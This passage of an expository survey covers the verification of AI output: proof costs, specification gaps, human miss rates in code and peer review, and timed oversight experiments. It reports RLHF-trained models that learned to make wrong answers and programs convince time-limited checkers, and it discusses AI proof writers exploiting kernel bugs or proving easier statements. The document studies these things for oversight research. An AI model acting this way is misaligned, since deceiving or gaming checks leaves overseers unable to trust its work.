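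Solberg prices the proof at 6.4 cents. Running the model once should then cost about 0.14 cents. If a processor core rents for five cents an hour, checking the proof costs about 0.03 cents, so each party that checks the proof instead of re-running the model saves about 0.11 cents. On these assumptions, a proof pays for itself only if 50 to 60 parties would otherwise have re-run the model. But some checkers cannot re-run the model because they have no GPU or no copy of the weights.

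Sable's proof is 134.8 MiB long, but even a tiny proof can be slow to check. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) measured proofs for one component of a language model. Making the model 16 times wider increased the proof's size only from 5.2 to 5.8 kB, but increased the time to check it from 13 milliseconds to 3.4 seconds.

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the proving work by accepting a weaker guarantee. Their provider commits to the value of every neuron in the model. The checker picks an output neuron at random, tests whether its value follows from the neurons that feed into it, moves to one of those at random, and continues back to the input. Testing isolated neurons didn't work well, because differences between two models usually appeared only in the later layers. The path test cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds, and in their experiments it detected every substitute model that behaved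 very differently. However, it doesn't prove that the answer is exactly right, and they tested it against only a few kinds of forgery attack.

### A correct run of the wrong program

*State of the Art Report* (2023) points out that cryptographic proofs do not compare a program with a specification of what it should do. Someone still has to decide whether it was the right program to run.

That decision can be harder than it looks because zkVMs run compiled code. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines how a compiler error could lead a zkVM to certify a program different from the one the programmer wrote. The proof would still be valid, so the checker would accept it.

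Proofs of AI models have a similar problem, because they need exact whole-number arithmetic and the original models don't use it, so Solberg converted each model into a whole-number version. On a standard text collection, the converted 32-billion-weight model chose the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Converted versions of two related models did score close to their originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Anyone who relies on such a proof has to decide whether the converted model is close enough to the one they wanted. According to Solberg, FlashProve, a similar system from Anthropic, accepts a reply that the provider cut short as if it were just a shorter reply.

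None of these proofs shows that the model's answer is correct. If a company proved that a particular model wrote a research plan, the people responsible would still have to read the plan.

### Formal proofs and their price

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification or that a theorem follows from its definitions. People do this with a proof assistant, a program that reads statements and proofs written in a formal language. Its core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

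The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the central program that controls a computer's hardware and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia reported a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. Designing and writing seL4 took about 2.2 person-years. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools that later projects could reuse. The check-to-do ratio was about 5 without the tools and 9 with them. Through the proof work, the team found 144 bugs in the C code that testing and use had not revealed.

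The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about as much work. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on large computer calculations, and its referees said they could not check it completely. In 2003 he started a project to formalise it, which he estimated would take 20 person-years. The project finished in 2014 with 22 contributors and several hundred thousand lines of proof. One part, which confirmed thousands of inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours.

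Computers can also produce proofs on their own, and these can be much longer. Three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that every way of dividing the numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups leaves a whole triple in at least one group. The numbers up to 7,824 can be divided without this happening, and a short program can check such a division. The proof for 7,825 took 800 processor cores about two days to produce and was almost 200 terabytes long. Someone reading 25 characters a second without a break would need about 250,000 years to read it. The team also published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can reconstruct the proof, and other researchers later confirmed the result with a formally verified checking program.

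A person can check what that proof is about in a few minutes. For each triple, the formula contains two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are

(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅),

where each variable records which group a number belongs to. The two clauses together rule out putting all three numbers in one group. The full formula has nearly 19,000 clauses, but a few lines of code generate them all, and those lines are the only part a person has to read.

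### When AI systems write the proofs

AI systems have made formal proofs much faster to write. In September 2025, Math Inc. announced that its AI system Gauss had formalised a strong version of the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out among larger numbers. Gauss took about three weeks and wrote around 25,000 lines in the proof assistant Lean. Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had started a project with the same goal in January 2024, and volunteers had only partly finished it after a year and a half.

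The seL4 team wrote about 18,000 lines of proof per person-year, not counting the time spent on tools. At that rate, the 17 million lines of Alpöge's formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have taken more than 900 person-years. The comparison is rough because lines of proof vary in how much reasoning they contain, and AI systems may write longer proofs than people do. Still, the labor of writing a formal proof no longer limits its length.

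Formal proofs can also be combined with cryptographic ones. Solberg reports that Anthropic proved in Lean that the method behind FlashProve is sound, meaning that a false claim passes with only a tiny probability. Anthropic tested the code that implements the method but did not verify it, so anyone who trusts a FlashProve proof is still relying on ordinary testing for the software.

### What is left to read

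When a kernel accepts a proof, a person still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, or, for software, the specification. These may be very short. The formal version of the Kepler conjecture considers any set of points that are at least 2 apart, which are the centres of spheres of radius 1. It claims that there is a constant c such that the number of points in a ball of any radius r of at least 1 is at most

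$$\frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2.$$

A reader can check that this is the right claim by comparing volumes. Each sphere has volume 4π/3 and the ball has volume 4πr³/3, so if the ball contains N centres, the spheres fill about N/r³ of it. The formula limits this share to π/√18, or about 74%, plus c/r, which approaches zero as the ball grows.

Some short statements depend on long definitions. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, the statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines, but it refers to the zeta function, whose definition builds on many others. The library proves that this function equals the familiar sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable in the complex sense everywhere except at s = 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader can check these two theorems instead of all the definitions.

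Software specifications tend to be much longer. The top-level specification of seL4 is about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code. At 30 seconds a line, reading it takes 41 hours, compared with 73 for the code. Each line is probably easier to judge than a line of code, because the specification describes what the kernel does without the details of how. The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct, and reading the specification would not reveal a mistake in any of them.

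A specification can also be wrong because it leaves something out. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

This kind of mistake has already produced a misleading result. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, a proof-writing AI system from the company Harmonic, a problem that Paul Erdős and three colleagues had posed in 1996. The problem is whether, for sets of bases such as 3, 4 and 7, every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of those bases. Aristotle found a formal proof in about six hours, and Lean checked it in about a minute. But the formal statement followed a later, looser wording of the problem, in which 1 counts as a power of every base. The 1996 paper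 had excluded 1, which makes the problem much harder. Aristotle's proof of the looser version was correct, but that version follows fairly easily from a result published in the 1960s, and the harder question remained open.

The people who noticed the difference knew the original paper. Less conspicuous errors can last for years. miniF2F is a collection of 488 competition problems with formal versions, and AI developers have used it since 2021 to measure how well their systems prove theorems. A 2025 review found discrepancies between the informal and formal versions of more than half of the problems, even though most competition problems are a sentence or two long and many research groups had worked with these. A short statement takes little time to read carefully, but people may still skip it or miss the error.

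### Does a proof too long to read force trust in the AI?

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) doubt that formal proofs can solve the problem of judging AI systems more capable than their judges. They argue that many tasks are hard to express formally and that the specification may be wrong. They also argue that having an AI system write the proof leaves open how people should verify it. If the proof is short enough for a person to read, a person could have checked the informal version, and if it is too long, "we are forced to trust the AI system we were trying to evaluate".

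The last argument does not account for the kernel, which applies the same rules to every proof, whether a mathematician, an honest AI system or a dishonest one wrote it. A 3-SAT verifier likewise checks a satisfying assignment the same way wherever it came from. A person who has read the statement and trusts the kernel does not need to trust the author. The kernel of HOL Light, the proof assistant in which most of the Kepler proof was written, is about 400 lines long. At 30 seconds a line, reading it takes a little over three hours, compared with 142,000 hours for the 17-million-line proof.

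Kernels do contain bugs. The developers of Coq, another widely used proof assistant, have found about one critical bug a year on average, some of which allowed proofs of false statements. People rarely run into such bugs by accident, but an AI system that benefits from having its proof accepted might search for them, and a very long machine-written proof gives it room to hide an exploit. The usual defence is to check the proof with a second kernel written by different people, so that a false proof is accepted only if it exploits bugs in both. The checker should also list the axioms the proof assumes, since Lean will accept a proof that assumes its conclusion as a new axiom.

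Marro and colleagues are right about the specification. An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof can prove something easier than the task it was given. The Erdős example had the same problem, although there people wrote the looser statement. Proof assistants also let users define their own notation, so a familiar symbol in the statement might not have its usual meaning. It is safest for a person to write the statement, or take it from a trusted library, and for the AI system to supply only the proof. Reading the statement then takes the same time whether the proof has a thousand lines or 17 million.

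Their point about coverage is harder to answer. Nobody has formally defined a safe research plan or a fair summary, and a kernel can check only formal claims. For claims about such things, Marro and colleagues propose the division of labour that Christiano and Leike suggested, in which AI systems report errors and people rule on the reports. They tried this on mathematics questions that AI systems had written for one another. The human judges held master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. Automated judges settled most disputes, and the human judges dealt with the rest in about 90 person-hours. They ruled on 61 claims in the main experiment and 125 in preliminary rounds. If the 90 hours cover all the claims, each took about half an hour, and if they cover only the main experiment, about an hour and a half.

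## Studies that plant errors and count how many are caught

The judges in the last section's mathematics experiment needed half an hour or more for each claim, but that time does not show how often they ruled correctly. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answers beforehand, so researchers plant faults in an artifact, give it to people who check it roughly as they normally would, and count how many faults go unreported. If the test also includes sound material, researchers can calculate the false-alarm rate by counting mistaken objections to it.

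Ordinary records can't be used to work out what share of bugs reviewers miss, because they leave out the bugs that nobody has noticed yet. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests from 182 software projects and counted files that a later bug fix touched as a stand-in for missed bugs. More than half of the files met that test, although a later fix may have nothing to do with the change under review. Files that drew more review comments were no less likely to need a later fix. This may be because comments prevent few bugs or because reviewers comment most on the riskiest files, and the records are not enough to tell which.

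Planting faults also makes it possible to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults in a program, along with 30 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers found 60% of the real faults too, so the program had 50 and still has 20.

### Reading speed and bugs in code

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied programmers who followed the Personal Software Process, a training method in which people log their working time and every defect they find. Reviewers who read at 200 lines an hour or slower caught nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. Reading speed still mattered after allowing for differences in ability. Nobody planted these defects, so the total includes only those that somebody eventually found, and the true miss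 rate is probably higher.

Many programmers know the limits given in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. It recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time, with a maximum of 400, and reading fewer than 500 lines an hour. These figures come from SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. The developer Mike Conley quotes a finding, apparently from the same study, that reviewers who read more than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. But clean code is quick to read and has few defects, so a low count can mean that the reviewer missed little.

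As a rough guide, a careful reading covers up to 200 lines an hour, and a review faster than about 450 lines an hour is suspect. Earlier sections assumed 30 seconds a line, or 120 lines an hour. At 200 lines an hour, reading the 8,700 lines of the seL4 kernel would take about 44 hours instead of 73.

Careful readers still miss many faults, and planting bugs measures more directly how many. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short Java files. They had planted two bugs and did not mention them. In one, the documentation specified a 10% discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. In the other, a missing "break" statement made the program add the British shipping rate and then double the price. About half of the reviewers found each bug (52 the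 first and 50 the second), and 30 found neither.

Security flaws can be harder to see. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 participants a change of about 140 lines that failed to check what users typed in. In one version, the flaw let an attacker insert commands into a database query, a well-known attack called SQL injection. In the other, the program accepted a negative number that benefited the user. Participants first reviewed the code without knowing that the study concerned security. They then reviewed it again after being told that it contained a vulnerability, but not what type. Sixty participants, or 41%, still could not find it. Participants found the SQL injection flaw much more easily than the other, although the same kind of fix would prevent both.

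### Journal reviewers and nine major errors

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, on papers with planted errors. The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, disguised their origin, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. Some attended a day of training after the first paper, some received a self-teaching package, and the rest had no training.

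In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported that the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, missing between 67% and 71% of them. The reviews were not hasty, averaging 109 minutes without training and 117 with it, according to a later meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

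The miss rate was much lower when counted by papers instead of errors. All three papers deserved rejection, and about three quarters of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second and third. An editor who only has to accept or reject a paper can tolerate the missed errors, but an author who corrects the three errors a reviewer reported and submits the paper elsewhere still has six left in it.

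The trial could not measure a false-alarm rate because it included no sound papers. Training made reviewers somewhat better at finding errors in the second paper. Reviewers who used the self-teaching package found 3.14 major errors on average and those who attended the training day found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months later the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

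Reviewers also search harder when they dislike the conclusion. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers at two orthopaedics journals each read one of two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the treatment worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version where the treatment made no difference, and were more likely to recommend the other version for publication. A reviewer's miss rate may therefore depend on whether the result is welcome.

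### Experts who checked an AI system's ratings

Those studies tested people on work by other people, but *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos. The system scores each video from 1 to 5 on ten scales, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives its reasons. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's scores and rated their agreement with each one, also from 1 to 5.

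Dong and colleagues changed 34 of the 120 scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. They later discarded eight of the changes, because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge that wasn't in the video. That left 26 planted errors to compare with 80 scores that were correct to within a point.

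If an agreement mark of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

In the earlier model of a noisy human checker, catching 44% of errors with 10% false alarms corresponds to errors that stand out by about 1.1 standard deviations. On that estimate, experts who objected to only 5% of correct scores would miss about 70% of the errors, and experts who objected to 20% would miss about 39%.

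The experts often doubted a score without changing their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI system's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Keeping their rating on the planted errors was partly sensible, since someone who distrusts a score has no reason to move towards it. But an organisation that records only the final ratings won't learn that the expert thought the AI system was wrong.

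The experts also had an advantage over most checkers of AI work, because they had already done the whole task themselves. Someone who sees the AI system's score first and has no rating of their own to compare it with might catch fewer errors.

### When faults are rare

More than a quarter of the scores in that experiment were deliberately wrong. A good generator makes far fewer mistakes. There is evidence from psychology of a low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

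In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects on a noisy background, as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained a tool, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Per 1,000 images, that makes 35 missed tools when half the images have one, 16 when a tenth do and 3 when a hundredth do. If people checked AI output in the same way, a generator that made a tenth as many mistakes would leave about a fifth as many in the accepted work. In Lijo's model, the accepted work would not improve at all over part of that range, because the checker spends less time on each draft as the generator improves. The people in Wolfe's experiment reacted much less strongly than the checker in Lijo's model.

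Radiologists also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported slipping 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not into the normal work of a hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily work, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

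Researchers disagree about the cause. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that much of the effect disappeared when people could take back their last answer, which suggests that some misses are slips of the hand by people who have got used to pressing "no". Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that the effect persisted for harder targets. The same group concluded that people see rare targets about as well as common ones but demand more evidence before they report one, which would mean that misses fall only if false alarms rise.

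This reluctance makes sense for someone whose objections keep turning out to be mistaken. In the video study, experts caught 44% of the wrong scores and objected to 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 28% of scores are wrong, as they were in that study, about 63% of objections are justified. If 1% are wrong, only about 4% of objections are justified, and the checker raises more than 20 mistaken objections for each error caught.

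One remedy is to keep planting faults permanently. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain ten real faults, and a manager adds 100 outputs with planted ones, so that one output in ten is faulty. If the checkers behave like the people in the 2005 experiment, they miss 1.6 of the real faults on average instead of 3, but they have to read 10% more outputs. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Wolfe's group also found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep a better threshold afterwards.

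A direct test on AI output would give people the same faulty artifacts at several error rates, with enough faults at the lowest rate to count misses. Lijo's test varied the rate, but only for an AI reviewer. Until someone runs such a test with people, applying the effect to reports or code means extrapolating from tasks in which people look at images. That seems reasonable for quick checks that resemble visual search, and less certain for a line-by-line audit, where the reader has to judge every step.

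### Attention over a session

Checkers also miss more errors as a session goes on. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour.

A similar test in code review varied the order of files. Fregnan and colleagues showed the file with the discount bug first to some participants and last, fifth of five, to others. They renamed the files so that the usual alphabetical order would produce both arrangements. When the file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The odds of finding it, meaning the ratio of finders to non-finders, were 64% lower in last place. For the missing "break", the corresponding rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily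 be chance.

The first file was visible on the screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. The two files with bugs were about 45 lines long, so even if participants spent all that time reading, they read the first file at about 315 lines an hour and the last at about 440. Both speeds are well above Kemerer and Paulk's 200 lines an hour. Tiredness is probably not the whole explanation in a review of fewer than 320 lines, and some people may have hurried towards the end. About three quarters of participants thought the position of the bugs had made no difference to them.

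Larger reviews in real projects show a similar but weaker pattern. Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a pull request lowers the odds that any given file will receive a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files lower the odds by about 60%. The share of files that a later bug fix touched rose from 56.7% for the first file in the list to 61.5% for the thirtieth. The rise is small, and alphabetical order also puts different kinds of files in different places, a problem the experiment avoided by swapping the files.

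### Disagreement between checkers

Average miss rates hide large differences between people who check the same thing. In the *BMJ* trial, 418 to 522 reviewers examined each paper and reported an average of 2.58 major errors, with a standard deviation of 1.9, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review and predatory publishers. It was therefore common for one reviewer to report one major error and another to report four in the same paper.

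Dong and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much the 12 experts agreed. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.38 when the experts rated the videos on their own. Their ratings of the same item had a standard deviation of about one point on the five-point scale. Alpha rose to 0.50 after the experts saw the AI system's scores, but seeing the same scores tends to make raters agree more, whether or not the scores are right.

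Some disagreement among checkers helps an overseer, because a second checker can find what the first missed. Two reviewers drawn at random from Fregnan's 106 would both miss the discount bug about 26% of the time, and three would all miss it about 13% of the time. Adding people doesn't help with an error that none of them can detect. One of the videos taught that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but copying happens before the division starts. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they did not know enough biology to judge. The AI system flagged the mistake.

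### Planted errors and real ones

Nobody had planted the biology mistake. Dong and colleagues excluded errors of this kind from their test because recognising them takes knowledge from outside the video, so their 44% applies to errors that the experts had the means to catch. Researchers often have to exclude such errors to be sure that a planted fault really is a fault, and this tends to make planted faults easier to catch than real ones.

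Planted faults can also be harder to catch or stranger than real ones. *BMJ* reviewers would not usually see papers as bad as the test papers. The little evidence on unplanted faults includes a study, cited in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial caught 29% to 33% of the planted major errors. These figures do not show which kind of fault is easier to catch, because looking for omissions in a report is different from looking for flaws in a trial's design.

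People check differently when they know they are being tested. The *BMJ* reviewers knew the papers were part of a study, and Schroter and colleagues could not tell whether this made the reviewers try harder or less hard. Some looked up the original articles. Of these, some assumed that a published paper must be good, and others realised that someone had tampered with their copy and searched more closely.

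Instructions can matter even more. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants review code with two planted vulnerabilities, and told some of them to look for security problems. They estimated that this instruction made participants eight times as likely to find the vulnerabilities, and that adding a security checklist brought no clear further gain. A miss rate measured on people who know what kind of fault to expect will therefore greatly understate how often other reviewers miss faults.

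A count of reported faults can also understate what a checker saw. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer said he had received another *BMJ* test paper, with eight planted errors, without knowing it was a test. He told the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if they wanted fuller comments. The journal's former editor had cited that test as evidence against peer review because none of the 300 reviewers spotted more than five errors.

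The people who complete these studies are probably more diligent than the average checker. Fewer than half of the reviewers whom Schroter and colleagues considered took part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67). Fregnan and colleagues kept 106 of the 372 people who opened their online code review, excluding anyone who didn't finish or who both left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes. That is reasonable in an experiment, but the miss rate at work includes reviewers who approve a change after two minutes without comment.

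Researchers also plant faults without trying to fool the particular people who will check them. The catch rate for planted faults will therefore overstate the share of errors those people would catch from a generator that has learned which mistakes they overlook.

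## Experiments that put checkers on a clock

Most participants in the planted-error studies decided for themselves when to stop checking. This makes the effect of time hard to measure, because people who take longer may be more careful or less skilled, or may have had a harder error to find. Some AI oversight researchers instead set a time limit and ask people to judge answers whose correctness the researchers know.

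### Why researchers limit the time

To test a method for overseeing very capable AI systems, researchers need checkers who can't do the task themselves and correct answers for scoring the checkers' verdicts. They can get both by limiting the time of only some readers. A reader who has 90 seconds with a story usually can't be sure of the answer to a question about it, so that reader stands in for the overseer. Readers who have time for the whole story can answer the question, so they supply the correct answer.

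Several of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. At 240 words a minute, reading one story takes about 21 minutes. In 90 seconds, a reader gets through about 360 words, or 7% of the story.

Lacking time is different from lacking knowledge. With enough time, a hurried reader will finish the story, but another hour with a proof in algebraic geometry may not help someone who has never studied the field. Hurried readers can also search the text for a name that appears in the question. The answer counted as correct is the one unhurried readers agreed on, which is less certain for questions about things like a story's mood.

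### Ninety seconds with a story

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reading an argument for each side helps a hurried reader. The researchers hired 14 writers to read stories and argue for assigned answers, about half of which were wrong. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story.

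They then asked 194 online workers to choose between a right and a wrong answer. The workers could study the question for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer, which revealed the story. When the time ran out, the story disappeared and they had 30 seconds to settle on an answer. For each question, workers saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with the quotations and arguments. Nobody judged the same question twice.

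| What the worker saw | Accuracy | Median time used |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 62.5–70.2% | 69 s |
| Story and quotations | 72.3–74.0% | 54 s |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7–71.7% | 57 s |

Each range covers three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers chose the wrong option. They kept only wrong options that had fooled most hurried readers in earlier tests or that most full readers had called the best distractor. The accuracies therefore apply to questions selected for being hard, and random guessing would score 50%.

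The quotations made workers faster and more accurate, but the arguments led to no further improvement. In a follow-up survey, about a quarter of workers said they had mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

Workers who spent longer on average were no more accurate. Extra time may still have helped, because workers chose when to submit. A good reader may answer quickly and correctly while a weaker one uses the full 90 seconds, so the effects of skill and time can cancel out. Accuracy also rose slightly with practice, by about four percentage points between a worker's first ten tasks and last ten.

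The pay gave workers little reason to take their time. They earned 15 cents a task plus 40 cents for a correct answer, so guessing immediately would earn 35 cents on average, compared with 43 cents for being right 70% of the time. To discourage guessing, Parrish and colleagues made about a tenth of the tasks easy questions and removed workers who got too many of them wrong.

### One minute or two

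Before the main experiment, they tried different limits on a smaller group of judges. In the first round everyone had 60 seconds. Several judges complained that they couldn't read the arguments in that time, so in the second round half of the questions had a limit of 90 seconds. In the third round half had 90 seconds and half had 120.

Raising the time limit from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference to accuracy, and judges were, if anything, slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. The small gains from longer limits were clearest when judges saw only the story.

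A simple detection curve predicts a larger gain. Suppose a reader knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest. On questions with two options, the reader's accuracy is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}.$$

Workers who saw only the story were typically 68% accurate, which means that they knew 36% of the answers. If they reached that share after 69 seconds and the chance of finding an answer stayed constant from second to second, their accuracy would be about 66% after 60 seconds and 77% after 120.

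The flat result suggests that most of the benefit came in the first minute, perhaps because judges searched for a keyword and learned little more, whether or not they found the relevant paragraph. Judges may also have submitted early. Parrish and colleagues suggest that even 120 seconds may have been too short, so that judges rushed as much as they had with 60.

Their comparison between 60 and 120 seconds is also weak evidence about time because it compares the first two rounds with the third. By the third round, the judges had more practice and the writers had learned which of their earlier arguments had won. Only the comparisons between 60 and 90 seconds in the second round and between 90 and 120 in the third avoid this problem, and each used different questions for the two time limits.

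### Five minutes, and permission to abstain

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, since debaters normally answer each other. They also set the time limit more carefully, using a pilot in which 32 freelancers judged the arguments first without the story and with no time limit, then with the story for up to five minutes. They kept the 16 who did best. Three quarters of this group's judgments without the story took at most 101 seconds, and three quarters of those with the story took at most 195. These add up to just under five minutes, which became the limit for each judgment.

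One study's 90-second limit was meant to stop people from finding the answer by reading the story, while the other's five-minute limit was meant to give almost everyone enough time for the arguments and quotations, even on long or difficult questions.

Judges could also abstain. Without arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time, were wrong 17.1% and abstained 8.0%. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%, and the counter-arguments hardly changed these figures. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

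Changing the payments had a larger effect on what the judges did. At first, judges could expect to earn more by answering than by abstaining if they were at least 60% sure. The researchers then raised this threshold to 75% and reminded the judges that abstaining was much better than being wrong. Without arguments, abstentions on the first judgment rose from 8% to 23%, wrong answers fell from 17.1% to 13.7%, and right answers fell from 74.8% to 63.3%. Judges were right in about 81% of the cases they decided under the first scheme and 82% under the second, so they had become more cautious but not noticeably better at telling right from wrong. Somebody else would have to check the cases they left undecided, and that time should be counted as part of verification.

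If half of the 8% who abstained would have guessed correctly, the judges who saw quotations but no arguments would have scored about 79%, compared with 72% to 74% in the 90-second study. The extra time may not explain this difference, because the 16 judges were the best of 32 freelancers, whom the researchers had chosen from 144 applicants, and they might have scored higher with 90 seconds too.

### The same clock and a more persuasive generator

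In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) kept the time limit the same and changed the generator. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people approve of. Usually, people compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The first model could improve its score by being right more often or by making wrong answers look right.

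Wen and colleagues tested two small models with seven billion weights each, one on QuALITY questions about stories and the other on programming problems. For the story questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and the argument for it. For the programming problems, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The table gives the miss rate, the share of wrong answers that these checkers accepted.

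| Task | Training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, 3 minutes | Judgments of answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, 3 minutes | General preferences between chatbots' answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, 10 minutes | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are percentage points. In relative terms, the checkers accepted 59% more of the wrong answers about stories and 62% more of the wrong programs. Random guessing between a story question's two options would accept half of the wrong answers, so after training the checkers did worse than guessing on wrong answers to these questions. The models had barely improved at either task.

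The checkers missed more errors after the model's training even though they spent at least as much time checking. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training. On the programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds after training, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that people wrote. One checker was 100% confident in a program that passed all four of the checker's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

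Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the claim that this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In their full post on ICLR Blogposts, they report that the training software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The model that scored the answers never saw the stories. The trained model therefore had no way to learn which answers were right and could improve its score only by sounding more convincing.

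They repeated one of the story experiments with full stories, a newer model and several smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They didn't repeat the tests on people or the programming experiment, in which the software had also cut about a third of the problem descriptions short. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real checkers often lack the time to read everything, but the original paper did not mention these choices.

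The criticism concerns how the misleading answers came about and doesn't affect the human measurements. People with a fixed amount of time accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. A detection curve measured on one generator's mistakes can therefore greatly overestimate how often people catch another's, even if the same people check both for the same length of time.

### Twenty minutes of research

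The people in these experiments could have found the answers with enough time, because the story or program was in front of them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who lacked the necessary knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Each had two possible answers, and experts had confirmed the right one.

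In the first of two experiments, 192 people each discussed four questions with an AI system that was right about 75% of the time when asked directly. They spent a median of about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by copying the AI system's answers. People who first saw an argument for each option were no more accurate overall, though they were more accurate on the questions the AI system got wrong.

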